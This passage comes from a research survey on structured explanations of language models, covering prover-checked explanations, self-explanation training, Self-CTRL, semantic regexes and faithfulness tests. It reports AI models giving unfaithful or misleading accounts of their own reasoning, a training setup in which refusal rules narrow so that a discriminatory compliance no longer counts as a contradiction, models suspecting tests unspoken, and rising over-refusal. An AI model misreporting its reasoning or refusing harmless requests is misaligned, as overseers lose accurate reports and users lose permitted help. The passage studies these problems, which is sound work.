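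Models hedged more when they defended the wrong option, so uncertain wording was the strongest predictor in the regression. The translation into Prolog removed words like "can" and "may", which were among the best evidence about which explanation to believe. IBE-Eval can use that evidence only because it also scores the original text.

### Checking explanations with theorem provers

A theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs and checks that every step is valid. In *Reasoning with Natural Language Explanations*, Valentino contrasts provers with language models used as judges, which can read any text but are inconsistent. A prover guarantees its result, but it works on logical formulas, so the explanation must first be translated. The guarantee extends to the explanation only if that translation is correct.

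*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model and the prover Isabelle/HOL to check whether a conclusion follows from a premise and an explanation. For example, the premise might be that a woman is playing the violin, the explanation that a violin is an instrument, and the conclusion that she is playing an instrument. The model analyses the grammar of each sentence and translates it into logic. The prover reports errors such as missing brackets, and the model fixes them. The prover then looks for a proof. If it finds none, the model writes an outline of one, and the prover tries each step separately. The model rewrites the explanation to repair the steps that fail, and the process repeats up to ten times.

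In one example, the conclusion is that some viruses have a coating of phospholipids. In the original explanation, some viruses have an *envelope* of phospholipids and proteins. The conclusion can't be proved until the model adds that an envelope is a type of coating, which a human reader would have assumed.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the prover accepted 41% of explanations of everyday scenes at the first attempt and 95% after rewriting. On two sets of school science explanations, the figures rose from 17% to 90% and from 7% to 73%. An earlier system, Explanation-Refiner, reached 69%, 38% and 31% with the same model. (Each set had 100 explanations.)

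These percentages count proofs, and some of the proofs rest on mistranslations. Quan and colleagues checked samples of 100 translations by hand. These are the percentages with each type of error in Explanation-Refiner:

| Model and type of error | Everyday scenes (e-SNLI) | Science (QASC) | Science (WorldTree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, variables | 9 | 18 | 33 |
| GPT-4o, quantifiers | 6 | 18 | 16 |
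| GPT-4o, implications | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, variables | 27 | 34 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3, quantifiers | 10 | 25 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3, implications | 3 | 9 | 23 |

The prover can detect errors in variables, but not errors in quantifiers or implications. For example, if a model translates "Some animals are mammals" as "All animals are mammals", the formula is still well-formed and may even make the proof easier.

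Quan and colleagues therefore have a language model compare each quantifier with what is true in the world. When they removed this check, the final share of explanations that passed the prover hardly changed for DeepSeek-V3, from 95%, 90% and 73% to 96%, 93% and 70%, but human readers found more quantifier errors in the translations. This share is thus a poor measure of how well the system translates explanations. It is also a poor measure of whether they are true, because a system that rewrites an explanation until it can be proved may do so by adding a false premise.

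Contradictions are easier to catch. Contradictory statements logically imply anything, including the desired conclusion. Quan and colleagues test for this by running the prover to see whether it can derive "False" from the explanation. If it can, the statements contradict each other, and the model has to revise them.

*Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) applies a similar loop to explanations of what agents intend. The prover checks the syntax and searches for a proof, and a language model repairs the errors the prover reports.

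### Checking the translation

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of a wrong formula that passes a formal check. The example uses a calculus theorem that, under certain conditions, a curve has a highest point, meaning that some point is at least as high as every other. If a translator swaps the quantifiers, the formula means that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, accepts both formulas as well-formed.

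The model may also correct a mistake in an explanation while translating it. The prover then approves the corrected version, and the mistake in the original goes undetected. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests for this by altering correct mathematical statements to make them false and checking whether the translations are false too.

Clark and Katz check translations with a hand-written grammar of English instead of another language model. The grammar produces the possible readings of a sentence, including those that differ in scope, and a fixed program turns each reading into a formula. A solver then looks for a situation in which the language model's formula and a reading's formula differ in truth value. FOL-Proof accepts the translation if the solver proves that no such situation exists. It rejects a translation only after searching all the readings it can handle, and otherwise gives no verdict.

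FOL-Proof was tested on translations by three small models, each with under eight billion parameters. On three standard sets of reasoning problems in simple English, 66% to 74% of the translations were correct. On a new set of longer sentences, only 23% were correct, and 43% weren't valid formulas, an error that constrained decoding could prevent. FOL-Proof's verdicts agreed with the reference answers at least 99.7% of the time. The small models were poor at judging translations. On a test with 1,000 correct and 1,000 subtly altered formulas for long sentences, the best of them accepted 99% of the correct formulas but also half of the altered ones.

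These error rates don't apply to the strongest models. Brunello and colleagues (2025) found that models such as o3-mini translate single sentences well when the prompt supplies the vocabulary, and the 2026 survey reports strong results for leading reasoning models under the same condition. Some older results disagreed because they were scored differently. GPT-4 got about 52% on one benchmark and about 80% on MALLS, whose main score ignores quantifiers, so a formula about *some* country gets full marks even when the correct one is about *every* country.

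Supplying the vocabulary removes a large part of the problem, though. Explanations about plants, buses and balloons come with no fixed list of predicates, so the model has to choose them consistently from one sentence to the next. FOL-Proof doesn't solve this either, because it doesn't match synonyms and needs separate naming conventions for each domain.

When Clark and Katz allowed a reasoning program to answer only if every sentence in a problem had passed FOL-Proof's check, all its answers were correct. But it answered only 26%, 57% and 70% of the questions in the three standard sets, because a single unconfirmed sentence kept the program from answering.

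The grammar can also accept a reading that no speaker would intend. FOL-Proof accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "Some A is not P", so it could read "Some plants are not healthy" as "No plants are healthy". Its target language, standard first-order logic, has no symbol for "usually", so FOL-Proof also can't verify the rule about the plant and the window in the sense its author meant.

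## Fixed-format explanations of a model's own behaviour

Many of the errors in translating explanations into logic come from small words such as "usually", "it" and "some". Researchers who want an explanation of a language model can avoid most of these words by asking questions with short answers, such as whether an output would change and what it would change to. They can also find the right answer by experiment.

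### How an intervention becomes a training example

Li and colleagues used the method from their quiz-hint experiment for three kinds of explanation. In two of them, the correct answer comes from an intervention on the target model. The explainer learns to write that answer from the question alone, so it has to predict the result of the intervention without running it.

The target model stays fixed while the explainer is trained. An explainer that starts as a copy of the target changes during training, so "self-explanation" here means that a modified copy explains the original.

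### Feature descriptions

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, and each of its 32 layers updates the list. Researchers can treat the list at one layer and one token, called an activation, as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to recognizable things, and these directions are called features. For example, if the arrows point strongly in one direction at the words Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a good description of that direction is "city names". A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features, can find features automatically. The set that Li and colleagues used has about 131,000 features per layer.

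The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database of feature descriptions that language models wrote after seeing text that activates each feature. The explainer receives a question about what a feature means, with the feature itself inserted as a list of numbers where a word's numbers would normally go. It answers with a short phrase.

Li and colleagues scored the phrases in two ways. For features held out of training, GPT-4.1-mini rated how similar each phrase was to the Neuronpedia description. They also tested the explainers on whole activations, which the training data did not include. Here another model used the phrase to predict where in a text the activation pattern would appear, and the score is the correlation with where it did. Both scores are out of 100, and the target is Llama-3.1-8B:

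| Explainer | Held-out features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five tries | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training on the model's own features was also data-efficient. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on held-out features, and Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

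The Neuronpedia descriptions are another model's interpretations, and many are poor. When Li and colleagues read 100 of the explainer's phrases that had scored zero, they attributed 43.5% to bad labels and only about 28% to real, avoidable mistakes by the explainer. For example, one feature activates on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but its label describes technical and computational terms. The explainer correctly wrote that it marks comparisons or contrasts.

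A feature description also gives only half of a causal explanation, because it specifies which inputs activate the feature but not how the feature affects the output.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests that second half. Suppose the target model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers run it on "Rome is the capital of" and save the activation at "Rome". They then run the Paris sentence again, but overwrite the activation at "Paris" with the saved one. If the output becomes "Italy", the information that determined the country passed through that place in the network. If the output is still "France", the overwritten activation made no difference.

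To keep the answers comparable, the prompt lists the options, in this case five countries and "unknown". Li and colleagues divided the layers into four blocks and patched one block at a time, with the saved activation averaged over the block. The explainer receives the Paris sentence, the token, the layers and the saved activation, but not the Rome sentence. It has to answer in one of two forms:

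```
The most likely output would change to <<<Italy>>>.      → (changed, Italy)
The output would remain unchanged from <<<France>>>.     → (unchanged, France)
```

A program can extract the pair on the right without a semantic parser, by looking for "change to" or "unchanged from" and copying whatever is between the angle brackets. It can then compare the pair with the result of the experiment. If the output changed to Italy but the explainer wrote that it would change to Spain, the first part of the pair is right and the second is wrong. Exact match, the strictest score, counts only explanations with both parts right.

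### Input ablation

Input ablation, which means deleting part of the input, is the quiz-hint experiment. The explainer answers in the same two forms as for patching. These are the exact-match percentages for both tasks:

| Target | Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |
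| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues adjusted the prompts until the untrained models nearly always followed the format, but the models still got the content wrong. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on 929 of the 1,395 test questions, but untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

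The patching scores are less impressive than they look, because an explainer that knew the target's original answer and always wrote "unchanged" would score about 50%. The researchers balanced the data so that the output changed in about half the cases.

### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

In all four comparisons in the table, the target's own copy explained the target better than the other model did. Li and colleagues take this as support for the privileged access hypothesis, which is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

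The term comes from philosophy. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person notices without having to watch their own behaviour the way other people must. By that standard, a correct self-report is not enough. One model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting for how randomly it picks words. Later experiments showed that its report followed the style of the sentence, which anyone could read, rather than the setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore defines the hypothesis more strictly than Li and colleagues do, requiring the model to reach internal information that an outsider can't reliably recover from its behaviour.

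An experiment by Li and colleagues helps distinguish between the two versions. They trained Qwen on the patching task again, without the saved activation. Its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, when it should have collapsed if Qwen's advantage came from reading that activation. The drop is about ten times the standard error, so Qwen does use the activation a little. But even without it, Qwen scored 5.8 points higher than Llama did with it.

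Part of that score probably comes from regularities in the data that any explainer could learn. In the test set for Llama, patching the last token of the subject in the first block of layers changed the output in 449 of 478 cases, while patching a word such as "capital" in the last block changed it in 22 of 370. These patterns can't explain why Qwen did better than Llama, since both could learn them. A more likely reason is that a copy of Qwen processes the Paris sentence much as Qwen does, so it arrives at the same original answer and likely alternatives. A score for Llama without the activation would help settle this.

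The same reasoning applies more strongly to the hints. Both answer forms include the answer the target gives when it sees no hint, so a copy of Qwen can find that answer by ignoring the hint and answering the question, whereas Llama would get different questions wrong. Qwen's 25-point lead may therefore show only that a model simulates itself well, which is useful but doesn't require introspection.

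For feature descriptions, the advantage depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's, not on whether the two are the same model. Llama-3-8B described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, and its activations on the same text are nearly the same. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 and Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama needs an adapter to convert the smaller model's activations to its own size. It scored 63.9 on held-out features with a randomly initialized adapter and 74.1 with one pretrained to align the two models' activations. Li and colleagues conclude that aligned activations predict how good an explainer will be. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this is a consequence of the architecture, not evidence of introspection, since a model works in its own representational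 space by construction and any other model has to translate.

Two other papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about the hypothesis. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped an observer predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. The advantage also held for models that don't write out their reasoning first.

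In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage. They replaced planted hints with surprising behaviour from real conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The training question is whether such an edit would change the behaviour. The answer is "Yes" if the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and "No" if it moved the rate by at most 15.

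Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This fits the idea that the earlier advantage in self-prediction came from simulation. A copy of a model can work out a single-letter quiz answer on the spot, but a model can't run through a whole conversational reply before writing "Yes" or "No".

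The evidence supports the weaker version of the hypothesis on some tasks. A developer who wants to explain a model's features should probably start from that model or a closely related one. None of these results shows that a model can find information about itself that a well-equipped outsider couldn't.

Training on these yes-or-no questions worked well. The models also improved on planted hints, which they had never seen in training, and did almost as well as the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations, with mixed results. The larger model became better at recognizing when a hint had decided its answer (from 59% to 68%), but the smaller one did not. On other behaviour, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions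 that were often wrong. The fixed format may have helped mainly because each "Yes" or "No" label came from a measurement, while the prose came from an investigating model's summary of its experiments.

### Reporting numerical decision weights

A model can also explain its choices with numbers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences and asked the models to report them. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options. Macbeth always picks the option with the highest total, where *w*ᵢ is a weight and *o*ᵢ the option's normalized value on that attribute:

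$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

Suppose Macbeth chooses between condos using only two attributes, with a weight of 60 on ceiling height and −20 on floor area. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 for these attributes scores 54 − 16 = 38, and one with values of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 18 − 2 = 16, so he chooses the first. A program can read the weights the model reports, calculate the choice they imply, and compare it with the model's actual choice.

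The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without mentioning the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were applying. They asked the models for the weights in separate conversations, so that a model couldn't infer them from choices it had just made.

A second round of fine-tuning gave the correct weights for half of the decision-makers, and the researchers tested the models on the other half. They also tested decisions for which the models had learned no artificial preferences. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and those in use:

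| Weights | Model | Before training on reports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Artificial | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| The model's own | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The original models, which lacked the artificial preferences, scored 0.10 and −0.01 when asked for the artificial weights, so the fine-tuned models were not guessing what most people want in a condo. This comparison doesn't rule out guessing for the last two rows, where common sense about what people want could produce both the choices and the reports. The improvement there is still notable because the second round of training contained nothing about those decisions.

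A correlation of 0.75 is close to the highest measured for people, about 0.80. But at 0.75, the reports account for only a little over half of the variation in the weights (0.75² ≈ 0.56). Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still score 1.

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models introspect. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes without introspecting. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes one possible mechanism, citing a finding that fine-tuning moves information about what drove a decision into earlier layers, where the model's existing mechanisms for verbalizing information can use it.

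### Self-CTRL: training explanations and behaviour to agree

All these methods need someone to supply correct explanations. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, remove that requirement. The model writes an explanation *e* of how it behaves on some kind of input and, in a separate context, produces a behaviour *b* on one such input. A function *φ* scores how well the two agree, and training minimizes

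$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{e,\,b}\big[\varphi(e, b)\big]$$

The model is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations, *φ* scores each against a sample of the model's behaviour, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Training can increase agreement by changing the explanations to fit the behaviour (explanation training) or by doing the reverse (behaviour training).

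**Coins.** In the first task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct imitates 100 biased coins. Asked to flip a coin, it writes a string of H's and T's. Asked to explain the coin, it writes a short program:

```
def flip_Coin_X():
    return {"H": 0.7, "T": 0.3}
```

A scoring program reads the probability of heads, *p*, and calculates how likely it makes the model's own flips. For *h* heads and *t* tails,

$$\varphi = \frac{h \log p + t \log (1-p)}{h+t}$$

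If the model wrote 70 heads and 30 tails, a program with *p* = 0.7 scores −0.61, one with 0.5 scores −0.69, and one with 0.3 scores −0.95. The score is highest at *p* = 0.7, so the model gains most by reporting the frequency it produces. A penalty discourages it from changing its flips instead.

The model first learned from example flips for all 100 coins, but saw correct programs for only 50. Self-CTRL then trained its explanations for 40 of the others, and the last 10 were for testing. The measure was

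$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\text{reported}_i - \text{actual}_i)^2}{\sum_i (\text{actual}_i - \text{mean})^2}$$

which, unlike correlation, penalizes reports with the wrong scale. A model that gave the average bias for every coin would score 0. On the 10 test coins, *R*² against the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model that had seen the correct programs for 90 coins scored 0.62. Ten coins are few, but the 40 training coins show a similar improvement, from −0.23 to 0.65, though nobody told the model their biases.

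In the second task, the explanation is a rule of two or three sentences about which requests the model refuses within a certain category, such as privacy. Because no formula can score such a rule, eight copies of the model act as jurors and judge whether a response complies with it. Four have instructions to favour a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, and four have instructions to reject one. The score is their average confidence that the response complies. The disagreement is meant to penalize vague rules, which each juror can read differently. In early attempts, the model tended to settle on the principle "be safe" for everything, which is hard to contradict and predicts almost nothing.

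Pres and colleagues tested the rules with an outside auditor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which read each rule and wrote one request that the model should refuse under it and one that it should answer. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests it should have refused. After explanation training, it refused 92% of them and still answered 99% of those it should answer.

These percentages depend on what the rules cover, and training made many of the rules narrower. In one example, a user asks the model to read university applications and flag minority candidates who might not fit in. The original model complies, despite its rule against promoting discrimination. After explanation training it still complies, but its rule for this kind of request now forbids things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives. The jury score rises from 0 to 1 because the new rule, which doesn't mention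 discrimination, no longer contradicts the behaviour. Rules like this also make the auditor's job easier, because they lead it to write extreme requests that the model would refuse anyway.

A second test is more convincing, because the auditor wrote 400 borderline requests without starting from the model's rules. It then predicted whether the model would refuse each one, with and without the rule. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the rule achieved:

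$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with rule} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The original rules had a gain of −0.09, so they made the predictions slightly worse. After explanation training, the gain was 0.81. If the auditor had been right 70% of the time without a rule, a gain of 0.81 would raise its accuracy to about 94%. The narrow rules seem to have been accurate about a model that complies with most things.

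Behaviour training, by contrast, reduced successful attacks on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, from 15% to 0.5%, but the rules' predictive gain fell to −0.29, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Training both sides together gave a predictive gain of 0.66 and an attack success rate of 3.5%. An auditor would change the rule, to make it describe the model as it is, while a developer with a good rule may prefer to change the model.

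### Semantic regexes

The coin program is fully symbolic but can express only one number, while a refusal rule can express almost anything but needs a jury. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a language between the two for describing features. The name comes from regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. It has three basic parts:

- A **symbol** matches an exact string, such as "color".
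- A **lexeme** matches any form of a word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring".
- A **field** matches anything in a category, such as "red" and "blue" for colours.

The parts can follow one another, "|" means "or", and "?" makes the part before it optional. A context marker limits a pattern to a subject such as politics. One of the paper's examples, with its parse, is:

```
[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]

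sequence
├── symbol "a"
├── optional
│   └── field "color"
└── field "flower"
```

The pattern matches "a red rose" and "a daisy". It doesn't match "the red rose", because the symbol requires the exact word "a". It also doesn't match "a red car", because a car isn't a flower.

An ordinary program can build this tree, count its parts and compare it with other trees. But it can't determine whether a daisy is a flower, so applying the pattern to new text still requires a language model or a person. Like a GLUCOSE rule, the format has a strict structure filled with English words.

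Boggust and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini rather than fine-tuning an explainer. They gave it a short definition of the language, some worked examples and the ten texts that activated a feature most strongly, and asked for a brief explanation followed by a pattern. The features came from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o-mini describe the features in free text, using two established prompts.

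| | Semantic regex | Free text, long prompt style | Free text, short prompt style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 41 | 139 | 55 |
| Same description from different example texts | 33.6% | 0.0% | 12.2% |

Boggust and colleagues report that the patterns are as accurate as free text. One measure was whether text written to fit the description activates the feature. On that measure, their statistical test, which allowed a margin of 5%, confirmed the claim in all three sets of features. On two other measures, it confirmed the claim in only one set each. The patterns were clearly better than the weaker of the two free-text methods on several measures.

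Consistent patterns are useful because large models contain many near-duplicate features. For example, two features in Gemma respond to the word "Advertisement". Their free-text descriptions differ, but their patterns are identical, so a program can find the duplicate by comparing strings. The patterns also become longer and more abstract in later layers. This trend is hard to measure in free-text descriptions, such as those natural language autoencoders produce for activations.

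In a study, 24 AI experts from the researchers' own institution read descriptions of features and wrote phrases that should or shouldn't activate them. For 9 of 12 features, they did at least as well with the patterns as with the other descriptions. Some patterns were too brief, however. One feature responds to days of the week inside full sentences, but its pattern was "[:field days of the week:]", so many people wrote a single word such as "Monday", which barely activated it. Another pattern, "[:field musician:]", describes a feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would also activate it.

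### Causal graphs of a model's decisions

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to explain how a model handles a whole task, such as deciding whether a patient has migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Their explanation is a graph that leads from concepts in the text, such as a headache, to the model's diagnosis. This is broader than a feature pattern, which covers one small part of a model, or a patching result, which covers one input.

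The target model does most of the work itself:

1. It diagnoses every patient description, and its own diagnoses replace the correct ones.
2. It proposes concepts that distinguish the diagnoses, and marks which diagnoses each concept supports in each text. A headache might support migraine and sinusitis but not influenza.
3. It rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time.
4. A causal-discovery algorithm, which infers a graph from the patterns of dependence in data, connects the concepts and the diagnosis.

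Real texts don't contain every combination of symptoms, so the model rewrites them to create the missing ones. For example, it might change "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" to "I feel a strong headache since this morning", which removes the sensitivity to light. The program accepts a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. If a rewrite fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. Each accepted text is the starting point for the next change, so one description produces a long chain of variants.

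These interventions are less precise than deleting a hint, because removing the mention of light may also change how severe the headache sounds. The same model also makes the change and checks whether it succeeded.

Nobody knows the correct graph, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested whether the concepts with arrows into the diagnosis predict it well. Across the three models, these concepts predicted the model's diagnosis 63% to 67% of the time, compared with an average of 56% to 61% for other sets of concepts and 33% for guessing. For positive and negative film reviews, the figures were 80% to 84% for the concepts with arrows and 75% to 78% for other sets.

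The average is easy to beat because it includes sets with very few concepts. A stricter measure is how often the graph's choice ranked among the three best sets. For diagnoses, it did so every time for two of the models and half the time for Qwen3-14B. The test is also partly circular, because each concept's value already includes the diagnoses it supports according to the model. And a good predictor need not be a cause, as the barometer shows. A direct test would change one concept in new texts and check whether the diagnosis changes as the graph implies.

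The graphs, which are not written by a fine-tuned explainer, suggest differences between the models that accuracy scores would not show. On the medical texts, the three models used similar concepts but connected them differently, and on film reviews they used different concepts.

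## Whether the explanation is faithful to the model

An explanation can be true about the world and convincing to readers without being faithful to the model that wrote it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers sometimes confuse plausibility (how convincing an explanation is) with faithfulness (how accurately it states what caused the model's output).

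### A true rule that the model didn't use

Suppose a model has to choose why some bread went mouldy:

```
Question:  Why did the bread go mouldy?
Option A:  Ravi kept the bread in a damp cupboard.
Option B:  Ravi forgot to charge his phone.
```

The model ignores the meaning and picks the option that shares the most words with the question. That is A, because of "the bread". It then writes an explanation in the format it learned in fine-tuning:

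```
Someone | keeps | bread | in | a damp place   CAUSES   the bread | goes | mouldy
```

The damp had no influence on the model's choice, even though the rule is true, most readers would find it convincing, and a parser can turn it into logic. When the options are changed to "Damp air got into the bag" and "Ravi sliced the bread on Tuesday", the model selects the slicing as the cause. As in the freezer example, checking whether the rule is true would not reveal that the explanation is unfaithful.

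An explanation can also be faithful to the model but false. This would happen if the model based its answer on a rule that full moons make bread mouldy and the explanation stated that rule.

Karvonen and colleagues found a real case that resembles the bread example. They prompted Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and in its written reasoning, it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

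Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, for example when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that someone will reoffend. They argue that evaluators shouldn't ask people whether an explanation looks faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model. They also argue that evaluators shouldn't compare the explanation with the correct answer, because a model's mistakes need explaining too.

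*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also lists utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals. Utility isn't evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this program because the highlights look more sensible when the model is right, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

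### The argument from structure

Structured explanations seem to offer a way to check faithfulness without relying on human judgement. The argument has three premises:

1. The explanation parses into definite claims about what made the model answer as it did.
2. Researchers can test these claims by intervening on the model or its input.
3. An explanation that passes the tests states the causes of the output.

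If all three are true, researchers can show that a structured explanation is faithful.

Parsing produces definite claims, but they may not be about the model. The bread rule, for example, parses into a claim about damp and mould. A checker can't assume that a model which writes this rule also answers by it, because that is what is in doubt. Formats such as "the output would change to Italy" avoid this problem because they make claims about the model. Such formats can still be vague. If a template begins "The model mainly relies on", someone has to decide how much reliance counts as "mainly".

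A common test of faithfulness is to erase the words the explanation names and see whether the model's answer changes. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, this assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently. The earlier example, in which two hints both point to B, violates this assumption.

Another assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this assumption is hard to apply to language models, because the same model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs. The paper also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can lower a model's accuracy. The behaviour a model explains may therefore differ from its behaviour when it isn't asked for an explanation.

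Experimenters can't intervene cleanly on some causes. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have acted as it did because it suspected it was being tested, but never wrote that down. An experimenter can make the prompt look more or less like a test, but can't simply delete the suspicion.

An explanation can pass tests of a model's behavior without stating the causes of that behavior. Suppose the explanation of the bread model is that it picks whichever option contains the word "bread". This explanation would pass every test about bread but fail on questions about cheese. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a single counterexample can disprove faithfulness, while a proof would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. Two different methods can also give the same answers on every input tested. For example, a program that looks up products in a table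 and one that multiplies agree on every pair of numbers in the table.

Every explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method of explanation to fail somewhere. They propose grading faithfulness on a scale, based on how accurate the explanations are for a particular model, task or group of inputs.

The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that structure makes an unfaithful explanation easier to expose. An explanation that has passed many varied tests deserves more trust than one that nobody can test. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) takes a similar position. It tested three restricted kinds of explanation and found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. It found no reason to trust free-form explanations more, which its tests can't evaluate.

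### What a Braid proof explains

The bread model wrote its explanation after it had answered. Braid's answers, by contrast, follow from its proofs. Without the rule that contact with light makes the plant healthy, the proof about Zoey's plant would fail. (The program might still find another proof with the same answer, so the one it displays needn't be the only support.)

But that rule came from a neural model, and the proof doesn't show why the model proposed it. The model may have captured something about plants, or it may only have learned that "plant" and "light" often occur together. This hardly matters for Zoey's mint, because a person can check the rule against the world, but it matters to someone who wants to know what Braid will do with the next story. If Zoey buys a plastic plant and the model was responding to the word "plant", it may propose that light makes the plastic one healthy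 too. A reader couldn't have predicted this from the proof about the mint.

Kalyanpur and colleagues list explicability as one of the advantages of symbolic reasoning. In Braid, the proof search has this advantage, but the neural models that supply rules and match words do not. Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing any claim that a system is "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the words in its input. Some researchers took the weights as a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful to the model.

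### Counterfactual simulatability

If an explanation describes how a model decides, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answers to other inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the same model to answer that penguins can fly.

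GPT-4 failed a test of this kind. It answered that a BLT (a bacon sandwich) is hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that, for religious reasons, people there don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered no.

Chen and colleagues had language models write variations of a question, then asked people to predict the model's answer to each from its explanation of its original answer. They left out variations for which the explanation implied nothing. Among the rest, people predicted correctly about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. This share, which they call precision, did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make them more informative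 about the model. Explanations written before the answer were not much better than those written afterwards.

Precision has a weakness as a measure of what the explanation contributes, because the reader might have predicted the answers without it. Later studies therefore measure counterfactual simulatability as a gain, which is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. (The gain reported for Self-CTRL's refusal rules was this difference as a share of the possible improvement.)

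Suppose an observer predicts the bread model's answers to 20 variants of its question, and word overlap favours the sensible option in 12 of them. Without an explanation, the observer expects sensible answers and gets 12 right, or 60%. The rule about damp and mould is true, but it leads to the same predictions, so its gain is 0. With the explanation "I pick the option that shares the most words with the question", the observer gets 19 right, or 95%, and misses one because of a tie. This is a gain of 35 percentage points out of a possible 40.

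In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. The gains didn't increase steadily with model size.

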